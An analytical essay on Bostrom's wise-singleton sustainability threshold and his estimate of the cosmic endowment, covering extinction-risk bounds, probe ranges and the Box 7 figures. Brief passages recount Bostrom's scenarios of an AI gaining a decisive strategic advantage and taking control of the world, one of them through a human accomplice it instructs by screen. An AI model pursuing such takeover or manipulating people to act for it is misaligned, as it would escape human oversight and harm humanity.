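# Bostrom's wise-singleton sustainability threshold and the cosmic endowment

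## The question Bostrom asks and the ideas behind it

In *Superintelligence* (Oxford University Press, 2014), a book about what might happen if machines far exceeded human intelligence, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks how capable an agent without rivals must be at the start to eventually shape the reachable universe. The agent could be an artificial intelligence, a world government or a binding system of treaties. Bostrom supposes only that it acts as a unit, is patient and takes great care to avoid its own destruction. He calls the minimum capability it needs the wise-singleton sustainability threshold, and concludes that this threshold is very low. He calls the matter and energy available to an agent above the threshold the cosmic endowment.

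At the end of chapter 6, on pages 99 to 104, Bostrom asks how much one agent could achieve if no others could oppose it. He has already described how an agent might reach that position. In chapter 5 he considers whether one project to build superintelligent AI would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that the project could dictate the future. In chapter 6 he turns to what a superintelligence could do, and sketches one scenario in which an AI that begins as software ends up in control of the world. He doesn't discuss what such a system would want until chapter 7.

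### Agents without rivals

Bostrom calls such an agent a singleton. He took the term from set theory, where it means a set with exactly one member. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) applied it to a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it can control the main features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory.

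This leaves the form of the agency open. A democratic world republic would qualify, and so would a world dictatorship or a friendly superintelligent machine too powerful for anyone to thwart. A singleton could also exist without anything that looks like a government, if all advanced cultures converged on the same values, or if a moral code spread because its followers favoured one another, until everybody else had reason to join. The people inside a singleton may pursue quite different aims, as the citizens of a liberal democracy do. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or aliens lived within reach.

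All these arrangements can solve global coordination problems. Rival states may each prefer a world without an arms race and still run one, because none can trust the others to stop. Another of Bostrom's examples, which bears directly on the threshold, is a race to settle space in which the competitors burn up the resources they are racing for. The economist Robin Hanson derived this outcome from a model of colonization. A singleton could settle space at whatever pace it liked.

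A singleton, as Bostrom defines it, can be good or bad. When one state among many goes wrong, its people can leave, its neighbours can overtake or invade it, and its reformers can use better-run societies as examples. A bad singleton has no neighbours, and with enough surveillance it might last forever. Bostrom nonetheless thought it more likely than not that Earth-originating life would eventually form a singleton. In the threshold question he uses the word neutrally, to exclude rivals and civil wars so that he can measure the difficulty that remains.

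### Getting ahead of others

An agent could end up without rivals by agreement or by winning. Bostrom spends more of the 2014 book on winning, and several of his terms relate to it.

One of the ideas behind Bostrom's question is takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence, which he follows until a system is vastly more capable than all of present humanity combined. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a medium one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. The length matters because it determines how many competitors remain at the end. Bostrom looked at six strategic technologies of the twentieth century, including the atomic bomb and the intercontinental missile, and found that the nearest follower trailed the leader by one to 60 months. A lead that long would outlast a fast takeoff but cover only a fraction of a slow one.

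A medium takeoff may or may not give one project a decisive strategic advantage, which Bostrom defines as a level of technology and other assets sufficient for complete world domination. His worked example on page 82 shows how a modest lead can grow. A project needs nine months to get from human level to the point where its AI does most of the work of improving itself, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. A rival starts six months later. When the leader finishes, in month twelve, the rival is still three months short of the point where its own progress would become explosive, and the leader has a decisive strategic advantage. As a rough historical parallel, Bostrom cites the United States between 1945 and 1949, when it was the only nuclear power and may have had a decisive military advantage, or at least been in a position to get one. A decisive advantage gives its holder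 an opportunity to form a singleton, but the holder may not take it, and the United States did not form one.

Bostrom also defines a superpower as a strategically important skill in which one agent far exceeds the rest of civilization combined. He lists six: intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. He adds in a note that an AI earning its owners several billion dollars a year would not have the economic productivity superpower, because the rest of the world economy would still be about ten thousand times larger. At most one agent can hold a given superpower at a time, because two agents cannot each exceed everyone else combined.

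### Power over nature and power over agents

Superpowers and decisive advantages are defined by comparison with other agents, so neither term is much use when there are no others. To describe what an agent can do in absolute terms, Bostrom distinguishes its direct reach from its indirect reach. Direct reach is what the agent can do with its current abilities, and indirect reach is what it can do after using those abilities to develop further ones. For example, an early AI might be good at programming but very bad with people. Winning over a hostile crowd would then be beyond its direct reach, but within its indirect reach if it could program itself to understand human psychology better.

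Bostrom first used the distinction between direct and indirect reach in chapter 3, to compare three kinds of superintelligence: a mind that works like a human one but far faster, a very large collective of cooperating minds, and a mind whose thinking is of far higher quality. Their direct reaches differ, perhaps with no clear ranking, but their indirect reaches are equal because each could eventually build the others. By the same reasoning, present-day humanity has the same indirect reach, provided that humans can eventually build some form of superintelligence. This holds even though a superintelligence could build another kind much sooner than humans could build any, because indirect reach ignores time. Whether it is fair to ignore the delay depends on whether anyone else is competing to get there first.

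Bostrom presents the threshold in the chapter 6 section "Power over nature and agents", which is based on a distinction between two kinds of power. Power over other agents depends on relative capability, while power over nature depends only on absolute capability. A hacker succeeds by being better than the people who defend the system, so skills that would have opened almost any computer in 1990 may open none today. A given rocket either can or cannot deflect a given asteroid, since the asteroid takes no countermeasures.

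Bostrom argues that even absolute capability matters little for an agent without rivals, as long as it starts above some minimum. If the agent can do research but lacks a technology it needs, such as a way to travel between stars, it can develop that technology and any others it requires first. This might take a thousand years where a cleverer agent would take ten, but nobody will overtake it, seize its laboratories or claim the stars in the meantime. It can therefore end up with the same abilities as the cleverer agent, despite starting far behind. This conclusion fails if the slower agent has a rival, since the rival may finish first and stop its research.

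Bostrom's own example is a highly capable agent, a superintelligence that controls a nanotech assembler, which is a device for building things molecule by molecule. He writes on page 100 that such an agent could already overcome any natural obstacle to its indefinite survival and, with no intelligent opposition, could plan a safe course to every technology useful for its goals. How much less capable could an agent be before the argument fails? There must be some limit, because the agent has to survive while it develops these technologies and has to be able to build on the capabilities it starts with.

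Bostrom opens chapter 6 of *Superintelligence* with the claim that humans dominate the Earth because their brains have a slightly larger set of faculties than those of other animals. *Superintelligence 8*, a post written for an online reading group on the book, reproduces a reply by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who pointed out that brains had grown much more in the ages before humans appeared, with no comparable gain in power. He suggested that a superintelligence might be to a human what an elephant is to a mouse. One participant in the group added that Bostrom credits human success to culture, which lets knowledge accumulate over generations. The participant also said that skill at storing and passing on information may have mattered more than general intelligence.

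These are good objections to the idea that more intelligence brings more power. They weaken the threshold much less, because Bostrom frames it in terms of a capability set, meaning all the abilities, technology and resources an agent starts with, and intelligence is only one of these. But the objections do indicate that the set must include some means of accumulating knowledge. Elephants without rivals would never reach the stars, because their indirect reach is hardly greater than their direct reach.

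### Probes, risks and the endowment

Bostrom thinks an agent could settle a galaxy without starting with enormous resources, because it could use von Neumann probes. A von Neumann probe is a spacecraft that travels to another star and builds copies of itself from the asteroids or planets it finds there. The copies travel on and do the same. The agent therefore needs only one successful launch, and the probes build the rest of the industry as they go.

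The idea of self-replicating probes is older than the book. *Technosignature Searches of Interstellar Objects* (2025), a paper on looking for alien technology among objects from other stars, traces it to John von Neumann's mathematical models of self-replicating machines, which appeared in 1966. Frank Tipler in 1980, and Robert Freitas and Francisco Valdes in 1985, used these models as the basis for probes that could spread efficiently through the Galaxy. No one has built such a machine, but *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) says large ones are within humanity's immediate capacities. It also responds to two common doubts, arguing that probes that sometimes fail can still spread as long as they multiply faster than they break down, and that copying errors need not build up until the whole line collapses if each generation preserves its instructions intact.

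A favourable opinion about feasibility is not a working design, but Bostrom's argument requires only that probes lie within an agent's indirect reach, even if building them takes many centuries. Faithful copying also matters to him because the agent that launches the first probe will shape the universe only if the probes that arrive in distant galaxies still serve its goals. He therefore imagines that each new probe's software is proofread repeatedly before it runs, with encryption and error-correcting codes to protect it against random changes.

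An agent that can develop whatever it lacks, given time, can still fail by not lasting long enough or by ruining its own prospects. Bostrom calls dangers on this scale existential risks. His 2002 paper *Existential Risks* defines one as a risk whose bad outcome would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail" its potential. A world war with conventional weapons does not meet the definition, and neither does a Nazi-style empire that falls after ten years, because humanity could recover from either, though both would be horrible. On page 115 of the 2014 book, he writes of the potential for *desirable* future development. The added word matters because a machine that killed everyone and then turned galaxies into paperclips would use the matter within reach very fully, and Bostrom still counts that as a catastrophe.

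Definitions of existential catastrophe vary. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys them and considers, among other things, whether to judge a catastrophe by how things turn out or by the prospects beforehand, and whether the loss is one of potential or of expected value. The threshold question mostly involves clear cases such as extinction, which rules out settling space. The choice of definition would matter more for a singleton that survived for ages but never left its planet.

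*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) describes "our great common endowment of negentropy", meaning order and usable energy, which the stars are running down unused. Bostrom based his estimates in that paper on the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. In his 2014 book, he widened the endowment to everything that probes from Earth could reach before cosmic expansion puts the rest out of reach. He estimated that this would be enough for at least 10<sup>58</sup> simulated human lives.

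The 2003 paper also explains why an agent might be content to go slowly. Each year of delay loses an immense number of possible lives, but galaxies last for billions of years, and one percent of a billion years is ten million. Bostrom concludes that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years, at least for a utilitarian who wants as much well-being as possible and does not discount the far future. He grants that the answer is different for someone concerned with people already alive, who would have to live long enough to see any of the benefits. Such a person has a reason to push technology forward faster and accept some extra danger. Bostrom therefore has to assume that his agent is patient as well as free of rivals, because an equally capable but less patient agent might take the quick route and die before completing it.

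## The threshold defined, and the case that it is low

Bostrom formally defines the threshold on page 100 of the 2014 book, in chapter 6, *Cognitive superpowers*. A capability set exceeds the wise-singleton sustainability threshold if and only if a patient system that has that set and understands existential risks could colonize and re-engineer a large part of the accessible universe if it faced no intelligent opposition or competition. The accessible universe is the region that holds the cosmic endowment.

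The definition applies to capability sets, regardless of who holds them. Humanity has many governments and is often shortsighted, but its capabilities can still exceed the threshold, because the test is what a wise singleton would do with them. In note 28 (page 279), Bostrom grants that intergalactic colonization is far beyond today's technology, that humanity is not a singleton, and that some external power might one day oppose it. None of this affects the threshold, because it is enough that settling the universe would be within the indirect reach of a wise singleton starting with what humans have now.

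Bostrom calls a singleton "wise" if it is patient and savvy enough about existential risks to ensure "well-directed concern" for the very long term. It need not be kind or just, so a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips could qualify. Bostrom excludes human rivals, and in note 25 he also assumes that no extraterrestrials will interfere and that we are not living in a computer simulation, since whoever ran it might interfere too.

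Bostrom gives no figure for "a large part", and he doesn't say how likely an agent must be to succeed before it counts as able. An agent with a one-in-ten chance is able in some sense, but on page 103 he writes of a course that leads "reliably" to the goal, so he seems to have a high probability in mind. Requiring a high probability makes it harder to show that the threshold is low.

Suppose the last humans alive are forty people on an island who are united, patient and well informed about existential risks. They are a wise singleton, but their capability set is below the threshold because one epidemic could kill them all. If Bostrom is right about present-day humanity, a world government that commands today's industry has a capability set above the threshold, even if it takes reckless risks with engineered viruses and may be destroyed within ten years. Two superintelligences at war are also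 both above the threshold, because each could settle the universe if the other did not exist.

Two related terms describe a civilization's actual condition. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom defined technological maturity as a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible. The philosopher Toby Ord uses "existential security" for a state in which existential risk is low and stays low. Humanity has neither, yet Bostrom places it above the threshold. A wise singleton with humanity's capabilities would have something close to existential security from the start and reach technological maturity much later.

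### The two attractors

In Figure 11, on page 101, Bostrom sketches how a wise singleton's capacity might change over time. He draws a short-term viability threshold near the bottom and the sustainability threshold somewhat higher. A species below the lower line, for example because too few individuals are left, soon dies out. Between the lines, it depends on luck whether a singleton goes extinct or gains enough people, territory or technology to cross the upper line. Once across, it will almost certainly keep gaining capability until it reaches some extremely high level. Trajectories in the figure therefore tend towards one of two attractors, extinction or astronomical capability.

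Bostrom thinks the gap between the two thresholds may be rather small for a wise singleton. In note 15 he suggests measuring it by the logarithm of the population that a given capability could sustainably support at subsistence level if all resources went to that purpose. With invented numbers, if viability required the means to feed 1,000 people and sustainability the means to feed a million, the gap would be three factors of ten. One future Bostrom considers, a universe with a billion people around one star in ten, would be more than twenty factors of ten above the sustainability threshold. The gap can therefore be tiny compared with the later growth and still be very hard for the first thousand people to cross.

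The figure is schematic, and Bostrom doesn't derive it from data or a model. It also concerns only capability, so a universe full of paperclip factories sits at the upper attractor. Whether likely futures divide as sharply in value is a separate dispute. If they did, it would make sense for people who care about the long term to make existential risk their sole priority, a policy that *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues against.

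### From superintelligence to stone axes

To show that the threshold is low, Bostrom considers three progressively weaker starting points. He begins with a limited superintelligence, which might have only some of the six superpowers. It exceeds the threshold if it also has an actuator (a way of acting on the world) good enough to start building better technology. In present-day civilization a screen would be enough, because the AI could use it to instruct a human accomplice. This example understates the requirement, since the accomplice can buy equipment and send samples to laboratories, whereas an AI alone on an empty planet with only a screen could do nothing.

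Bostrom next considers present-day humanity, supposing it were unified and wise. Such a singleton would need no futuristic technology at the start. It could put off synthetic biology, human enhancement, molecular nanotechnology and machine intelligence while it improved its schools, its information technology and its ways of making collective decisions. It could then use these to review its options thoroughly before taking any dangerous step. Bostrom writes that humanity falls short of this scenario "merely" because it is neither a singleton nor wise.

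Bostrom is more tentative about the humans of 20,000 years ago, who had stone axes, bone tools, spear-throwers and fire. He says one *could* argue that they were already above the threshold, since they perhaps had an excellent chance of surviving to the present era. He admits that this is an odd claim, because no singleton could realistically have formed then. In the reading group behind *Superintelligence 8*, one participant objected that the capabilities of people at that time were closer to a chimpanzee's than to those of a modern human with technology and the internet. Another answered that Paleolithic humans had spread over the whole planet, which chimpanzees never did. The objection concerns what these people could do directly. The reply is more relevant, because a species that lives in many climates is hard to kill off. But surviving for 20,000 years would only bring them to where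 humanity is today, so this case depends on the previous one.

### Surviving the wait

A singleton that postpones dangerous technologies must survive in the meantime. Bostrom says that existential risks not caused by humans are small over the relevant timescales, and that safe measures could reduce them further. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019), Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall calculated how high the natural risk of extinction could be, given how long humans have already survived.

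Snyder-Beattie and colleagues assume a constant yearly extinction rate μ, so the chance of surviving *t* years is e<sup>−μt</sup>. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the risk were 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of lasting that long would be about one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 a year the chance would be one in ten, and they say with modest confidence that the rate is below this as well. If they instead count the two million years of the genus *Homo*, the same one-in-ten standard gives an upper limit of 1 in 870,000 a year.

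For a singleton that waits *n* years at a yearly risk *r*, the chance of extinction is 1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The three ceilings give the following results:

| Ceiling on yearly risk | Over 1,000 years | Over 10,000 years | Over 100,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 14,000 | 7% | 51% | over 99% |
| 1 in 87,000 | 1.1% | 11% | 68% |
| 1 in 870,000 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 11% |

These are upper limits, and the real risk may be far lower. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues count 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years. Some very large volcanic eruptions may occur every 17,000 years, but humanity survived the worst of the past two million years, which happened 74,000 years ago. Communities in South Africa thrived both before and after it. *Extinction of the human species* gives a more general reason to think the risk is low. To cause human extinction, a catastrophe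 would have to kill nearly everyone in very different environments and leave the few survivors unable to support themselves or reproduce.

One objection is survivorship bias: only a species that survived can look back at its record, so a long record might reflect luck. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled this by supposing that humans had to pass some further step, such as language or science, before they could study their own past. If the probability of that step is constant over time, the bias raises the ceilings by less than a factor of two, however rare the step is. When extinction is likely, the few species that pass the step tend to do so early, so their records are short. The bias becomes severe only if the step almost never happens early. The researchers find this implausible, partly because artwork and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa more than 100,000 years before they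 became widespread elsewhere.

The bounds cover only risks that have stayed constant or fallen, and the authors offer no similar guarantee about nuclear war or climate change. This matters less for Bostrom's singleton than for the real world, since a singleton has no rival states to fight and can choose not to develop new weapons. A more serious gap is that an eruption might destroy the singleton without destroying the species. The survivors could be numerous and divided, and we can't estimate from the fossil record how often disasters break up world governments.

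### What delay costs

Waiting also uses up time in which the universe could have been full of life. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom estimated that each second of delay in settling the Virgo Supercluster loses about 10<sup>29</sup> potential lives if people are simulated, and over ten trillion if they are biological. But by the paper's trade-off between delay and risk, a 10,000-year pause is worthwhile if it reduces the risk of failure by a thousandth of a percentage point.

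Natural disasters during the pause could matter much more than the lost time. At the 1 in 87,000 ceiling, the pause would have to remove about 11 percentage points of other risk to break even, roughly ten thousand times what the lost time alone requires. Bostrom's trade-off therefore does not mean that a singleton could safely wait ten million years. Even a natural risk of 1 in 870,000 a year, the lowest of the ceilings, would give it about one chance in 100,000 of lasting that long, so it would have to spend some of the time making itself safer.

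In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks how long a delay would be best for people already alive. He assumes they have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it, if medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If *x* is the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone, an immediate launch raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which means *x* must be below about 97 percent. Once he allows for safety research that reduces the danger over time, the best delay is typically less than ten years.

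This limits the claim that waiting loses little but does not overturn it. In a note to the 2026 paper, Bostrom repeats that very long delays can be best from an impersonal perspective, which also counts people who may never exist. He left the impersonal analysis for later, and in his preface to the online posting of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he warns that it might never get done. The choice of perspective matters for a singleton made up of mortal people. The voters of a world republic might want a cure for ageing in their own lifetimes, and the republic would have to refuse them for generations to follow the slow plan. A machine singleton that doesn't age would not face this pressure.

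In the 2026 model, a discount rate of 3 percent a year tends to lengthen the best delay, because centuries of extra life then count for less. Bostrom argues, in note 19 to chapter 7 of the 2014 book, that an agent that discounts the future would not stop expanding at some late date, since discounting shrinks the value of the resources spent on later probes as well as their rewards. He allows for a constant factor between the two, but this could be large. At 1 percent a year, a reward that arrives 1,000 years after the spending is worth about 21,000 times less than an immediate one, so such an agent might never launch the first probe.

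### Whether growth is almost certain

*Survival Strategies* (Eubanks, 2008) examines what it would take for anything to survive forever. If something survives each year with the same probability *p*, its chance of lasting *n* years is *p*<sup>*n*</sup>, which shrinks towards zero unless *p* is exactly one. To have any chance of lasting forever, even a patient agent must therefore keep reducing its yearly risk quickly enough that eventual death is not certain.

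Making copies is one way to do this. Suppose each copy has a 50 percent chance of failing in a given year, and the owner starts with one, adds another every year, and replaces any that fail as long as one survives. The chance that at least one copy survives every year, forever, is then about 29 percent. This holds only if the copies fail independently. If some common cause has a fixed chance of destroying them all each year, the chance of long-run survival again falls to zero.

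A single system without copies has to keep getting better at predicting its environment, which, Eubanks points out, includes the system itself. If it can rewrite its own rules, it might one day remove the rule that keeps it alive. Alan Turing proved that no method can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, and Eubanks applies this result to systems that might destroy themselves. The argument is weaker than it sounds because, as Eubanks acknowledges, a system may still be able to check its own design. Bostrom's singleton also only has to last until it has settled a large part of the accessible universe, though that could take billions of years.

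Robin Hanson has a more practical worry, that a world government would decay from within because no competitor could replace it. Bostrom allows for something similar in note 18 to chapter 7, where he says a singleton unsure of its own stability might avoid technologies that would help rebels or make its collapse more dangerous. This would be prudent, but a von Neumann probe could be very useful to rebels, so such a singleton might put off the technology it needs to settle space.

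Once the singleton has launched probes, it has copies in many places, and no asteroid or supervolcano can destroy them all. Bostrom thinks error correction could make inherited mutations arbitrarily unlikely, so that the original values would still govern distant regions that can no longer communicate. But copies with identical software also share its faults, so they lack the independence that the mathematics requires. Eubanks adds that probes would have to be able to mutate to adapt to unexpected conditions, but might then evolve into competitors of their maker. There may be no mutation rate that avoids both problems. Bostrom could reply that an intelligent probe can learn without changing its goals, but its makers would have to be confident that learning would not change them.

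Settlement can also create risks. *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis* discusses vacuum decay, a theoretical event in which a very high-energy experiment could tip space into a more stable state. The change would spread at the speed of light and alter the physics of everything it reached. The post quotes Ord's argument that 100 billion settled star systems would accumulate 100 billion centuries' worth of this risk every century. If each system had only a one-in-a-trillion chance per century of triggering vacuum decay, it would be expected to happen somewhere in the galaxy about once every thousand years.

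Nobody knows whether such a collapse is possible. The post puts the chance that dangers of this kind are real and could destroy a galactic civilization at 20 to 70 percent, depending on the day. One remedy in the post is to send the same AI systems to every star, so that none decides to run the experiment. Bostrom's error-corrected probes would do this, but a mistake in the shared design would be present everywhere. Figure 11 leaves out dangers that grow with settlement, and if those dangers are real, "almost certainly" is too strong.

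### How much depends on wisdom

One can object that Bostrom makes the threshold low by stipulation. A singleton that stays united, recognizes which inventions could be fatal and keeps to a plan for 10,000 years has already solved most of the problems that might have stopped it. Foresight and self-control are also abilities, and if he counted them in the capability set, along with tools and population, present-day humanity might well fall below the threshold.

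The objection is strongest against the Stone Age example. In note 26 Bostrom says that a wise singleton that grasped the idea of evolution could in principle have slowly raised its collective intelligence through selective breeding. As far as anyone knows, nobody had that idea 20,000 years ago, so Bostrom's singleton has scientific knowledge that the real people lacked, and knowledge surely belongs to the capability set.

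But wisdom alone would not save the forty people on the island or enable elephants to reach other stars. Bostrom's argument also requires a reasonably safe order in which to develop technologies. If every route to interstellar probes required an invention that killed its makers half the time, whatever precautions they took, even the wisest singleton would have at most a 50% chance of success. Bostrom does not prove that a safe order exists, but if one does, better schools and better collective decisions would help a singleton find it.

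The singleton may not need much wisdom at the start, since Bostrom's plan for present-day humanity includes investing in ways to become wiser. A singleton with enough foresight to make that investment, and to avoid the dangerous technologies in the meantime, could gain the remaining wisdom later. Bostrom does not estimate how much foresight that would take.

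## The cosmic endowment: how the numbers are reached and how well they hold

In Box 7 of the 2014 book (pages 101 to 103), Bostrom estimates the resources available to an agent above the threshold. He starts with the number of stars that probes could reach, then works out how many people could live around them, and then how many could live as computer programs. His final figure is at least 10<sup>58</sup> human lives.

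### Rebuilding Box 7

Bostrom puts the number of reachable stars at about 6 × 10<sup>18</sup> for probes travelling at half the speed of light, and 2 × 10<sup>20</sup> for probes at 99% of it. Cosmic expansion carries everything else out of reach. He lists his inputs in note 16, but mislabels 9.9 × 10<sup>–30</sup> grams per cubic centimetre as the density of ordinary matter. That is roughly the density of everything in the universe, including dark matter and dark energy, and ordinary matter makes up only about 4.6% of it.

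With that correction, the calculation gives Bostrom's numbers. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) calculated that probes launched at 99% of light speed could travel 4.09 billion parsecs, or about 13 billion light years. A sphere of that radius contains about 3.8 × 10<sup>54</sup> grams of ordinary matter. Bostrom assumes that a tenth of this matter lies in galaxies, that stars make up 80% of that tenth, and that an average star has 0.7 times the mass of the Sun. This gives 2.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> stars, and the same steps at half light speed give 6.1 × 10<sup>18</sup>.

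For people with bodies, Bostrom supposes that one star in ten has a planet that is habitable or could be made so, and that each such planet supports a billion people for a billion years. At a century per life, that is ten million generations:

10<sup>20</sup> stars × 0.1 × 10<sup>9</sup> people × 10<sup>7</sup> centuries = 10<sup>35</sup> lives

He raises this to perhaps 10<sup>43</sup> by assuming people would live in O'Neill cylinders, huge rotating habitats built from dismantled planets and other material. He doesn't show the steps for this increase.

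The largest total comes from computation. Bostrom imagines a Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors around a star, which would capture about 10<sup>26</sup> watts from a star like the Sun. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes at least *kT* ln 2 of energy, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* the temperature. At 300 K, about room temperature, this is 2.9 × 10<sup>–21</sup> joules, so the Sun's full 3.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> watts could pay for about 10<sup>47</sup> erasures a second. The rest is multiplication:

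10<sup>47</sup> operations per second × 10<sup>20</sup> stars × 10<sup>18</sup> seconds of starlight = 10<sup>85</sup> operations

A whole brain emulation is a computer model of a brain, detailed enough to think as the brain does. Bostrom takes 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second as a typical estimate of what one would need, so a hundred years of experience would take about 10<sup>27</sup> operations. Dividing 10<sup>85</sup> operations by 10<sup>27</sup> gives 10<sup>58</sup> lives.

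These inputs differ a great deal in how well anyone knows them:

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Density of matter and rate of expansion | as above | Measurement, within a cosmological model |
| Stars with a usable planet | 10% | Partly measurement: 7.6% from Sun-like stars alone |
| Speed of probes | 50% to 99% of light speed | Engineering guess |
| People per planet | a billion, for a billion years | Guess about how people would live |
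| Power per star | 10<sup>26</sup> watts | Measured for the Sun; capturing it is an engineering guess |
| Energy per operation | Landauer limit at 300 K | Physical theory; getting close to it is an engineering guess |
| Operations per emulated life | 10<sup>27</sup> | Guess about how much detail a mind requires |
| Worth of an emulated life | same as any human life | Moral assumption |

### Is it a lower bound?

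Bostrom calls 10<sup>58</sup> a lower bound because a mature civilization might compute reversibly, which avoids erasing bits, or wait for a colder universe, or find better sources of energy than starlight. Some of his simplifications raise the estimate, however. He treats one erased bit as one operation, although a single operation on a long number could erase dozens. He also counts 10<sup>18</sup> seconds of light, about 32 billion years, from every star, as if the collectors were already in place. Ord (2021) calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that even travellers at light speed would need 30 billion years to reach half of the galaxies within range. Many of today's stars would have burned out by then, though small ones last for trillions of years and new ones will keep forming.

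These corrections might remove two or three powers of ten, but the possible gains are much larger. Ord notes that stars radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light, whereas matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7%. Waiting could help even more, because in 500 billion years the background temperature of space will be a trillionth of today's 2.7 K, and the same energy could then allow a trillion times as many erasures. Ord warns that perhaps no hardware can work at such temperatures, and adds that other researchers have questioned whether waiting would help.

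Bostrom's 10<sup>20</sup> stars at 10<sup>26</sup> watts each give a total of 10<sup>46</sup> watts, which roughly agrees with Ord's estimate of 4 × 10<sup>46</sup> watts for everything within reach. The agreement is partly luck, because Ord counts between 10<sup>21</sup> and 10<sup>23</sup> stars, most of them dimmer than the Sun.

If known physics holds and a civilization settles the whole endowment, 10<sup>58</sup> is a reasonable lower bound on what it could support. Newberry notes in *How many lives does the future hold* that such estimates are of how many people could exist, not how many will exist in expectation. If settlement on this scale had one chance in a thousand, the expected number would be 10<sup>55</sup>, and lower still after allowing for futures in which the settlers build something other than minds.

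### How far probes could get

Armstrong and Sandberg set out to determine whether one solar system could launch probes to billions of galaxies. They assume a replicator of 30 grams, including its artificial intelligence and manipulator arms. This is a guess guided by natural examples such as the acorn, which weighs about a gram and grows into a tree that produces more acorns. Their upper limit is 500 tons, the mass of a replicator that Robert Freitas designed in 1980 using much more conservative technology.

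Launching a probe is easier than stopping it, because the machinery that accelerates it can stay at home. To stop, the probe must carry its own fuel, and the amount needed rises steeply with speed. Braking a 30-gram replicator from half light speed by nuclear fission takes a probe of about 31 tons. Braking it from 99% of light speed would take 2.9 × 10<sup>27</sup> kilograms, more than the mass of Jupiter. Armstrong and Sandberg therefore pair each fuel with a speed from which it can practically stop a probe. For power, they propose dismantling Mercury to build solar collectors. This would take about 31 years, because the first collectors would power the construction of the rest.

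| Braking method | Launch speed | Probe mass | Galaxies in range | Sun's output needed | With a 500-ton replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% of light speed | 35 tons | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tons | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.13 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
| None, slowed by cosmic expansion | 99% | 1 kg | 4.13 billion | 24 minutes | 754 years |

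The last column matters most for Bostrom's argument. Even if the replicator is more than ten million times heavier than hoped, the project takes less time than has passed since the last ice age, and a patient singleton could wait that long.

Armstrong and Sandberg name intergalactic dust and rocket efficiency as their weakest assumptions. At 99% of light speed, hitting a grain of about a billionth of a gram, too small to see, releases about as much energy as a grenade. Their plan therefore sends 40 probes to each galaxy to be confident that one arrives.

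The number of probes needed grows exponentially with the density of dust. If large grains were ten times as common, the same formula would give hundreds of trillions of probes per galaxy. At 80% of light speed or below, the number would rise from fewer than two to at most about a thousand. Slower probes would therefore be preferable if space were that dusty, and the endowment would be smaller.

Ord gets a larger region by a different method. He calculates that light leaving Earth today could eventually reach anything now within 16.5 billion light years, a region containing about 20 billion galaxies. Bostrom's note 18 gives 6 billion, and much of the difference depends on how many faint galaxies one counts. Two older papers that Bostrom cites put the edge of the region in nearly the same place as Ord does. *A Map of the Universe* puts it at a redshift (the stretching of light by expansion)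 of 1.69 and *The Long-Term Future of Space Travel* at 1.7, compared with Ord's 1.8.

A coasting probe gradually loses speed relative to the galaxies it passes, and Ord estimates that this can reduce its range by up to half. Armstrong and Sandberg's slowest probes lose about that much. They reach 4 billion light years, while a probe that maintained half the speed of light would reach just over 8 billion. Since volume grows with the cube of distance, stopping along the way to accelerate again would multiply Bostrom's lower star count by about eight.

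Ord also corrects a common mistake that Bostrom makes on page 100, where Bostrom equates the accessible universe with the Hubble volume. The Hubble volume is the region within which galaxies recede from us more slowly than light, and its radius is 14.4 billion light years. Light from here can still reach some galaxies beyond it, so the accessible universe is about 50% larger by volume. The mistake does not affect Box 7.

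Signals could return home only from the inner half of the reachable region's radius, which contains one-eighth of its volume. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) concludes that if settlers travel at close to light speed, observers in the home galaxy will never see seven-eighths of the final civilization become established. Bostrom's singleton would therefore have to get its probes right before launch, because it could never check on most of them.

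### If dark energy changes

All these distances assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density. In March 2025, results from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), based on nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars, strengthened the case that dark energy is weakening. According to Space Daily's *In March 2025, DESI used nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars* (2026), the evidence for weakening came from combining DESI's map with other data, and a 2026 result has shifted part of that evidence back towards a constant density.

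The newest reports mostly favour the view that dark energy changes over time. Lea (2026), in *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving*, describes a catalogue of exploding stars that, like DESI's results, suggests dark energy may be changing. Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) reports that the final results of a 20-year galaxy survey don't quite fit the standard theory. Lea (2026) reports in *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe* that expansion is still speeding up for now. But Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, mentions a remote possibility that expansion will one day reverse and end in a collapse called the Big Crunch.

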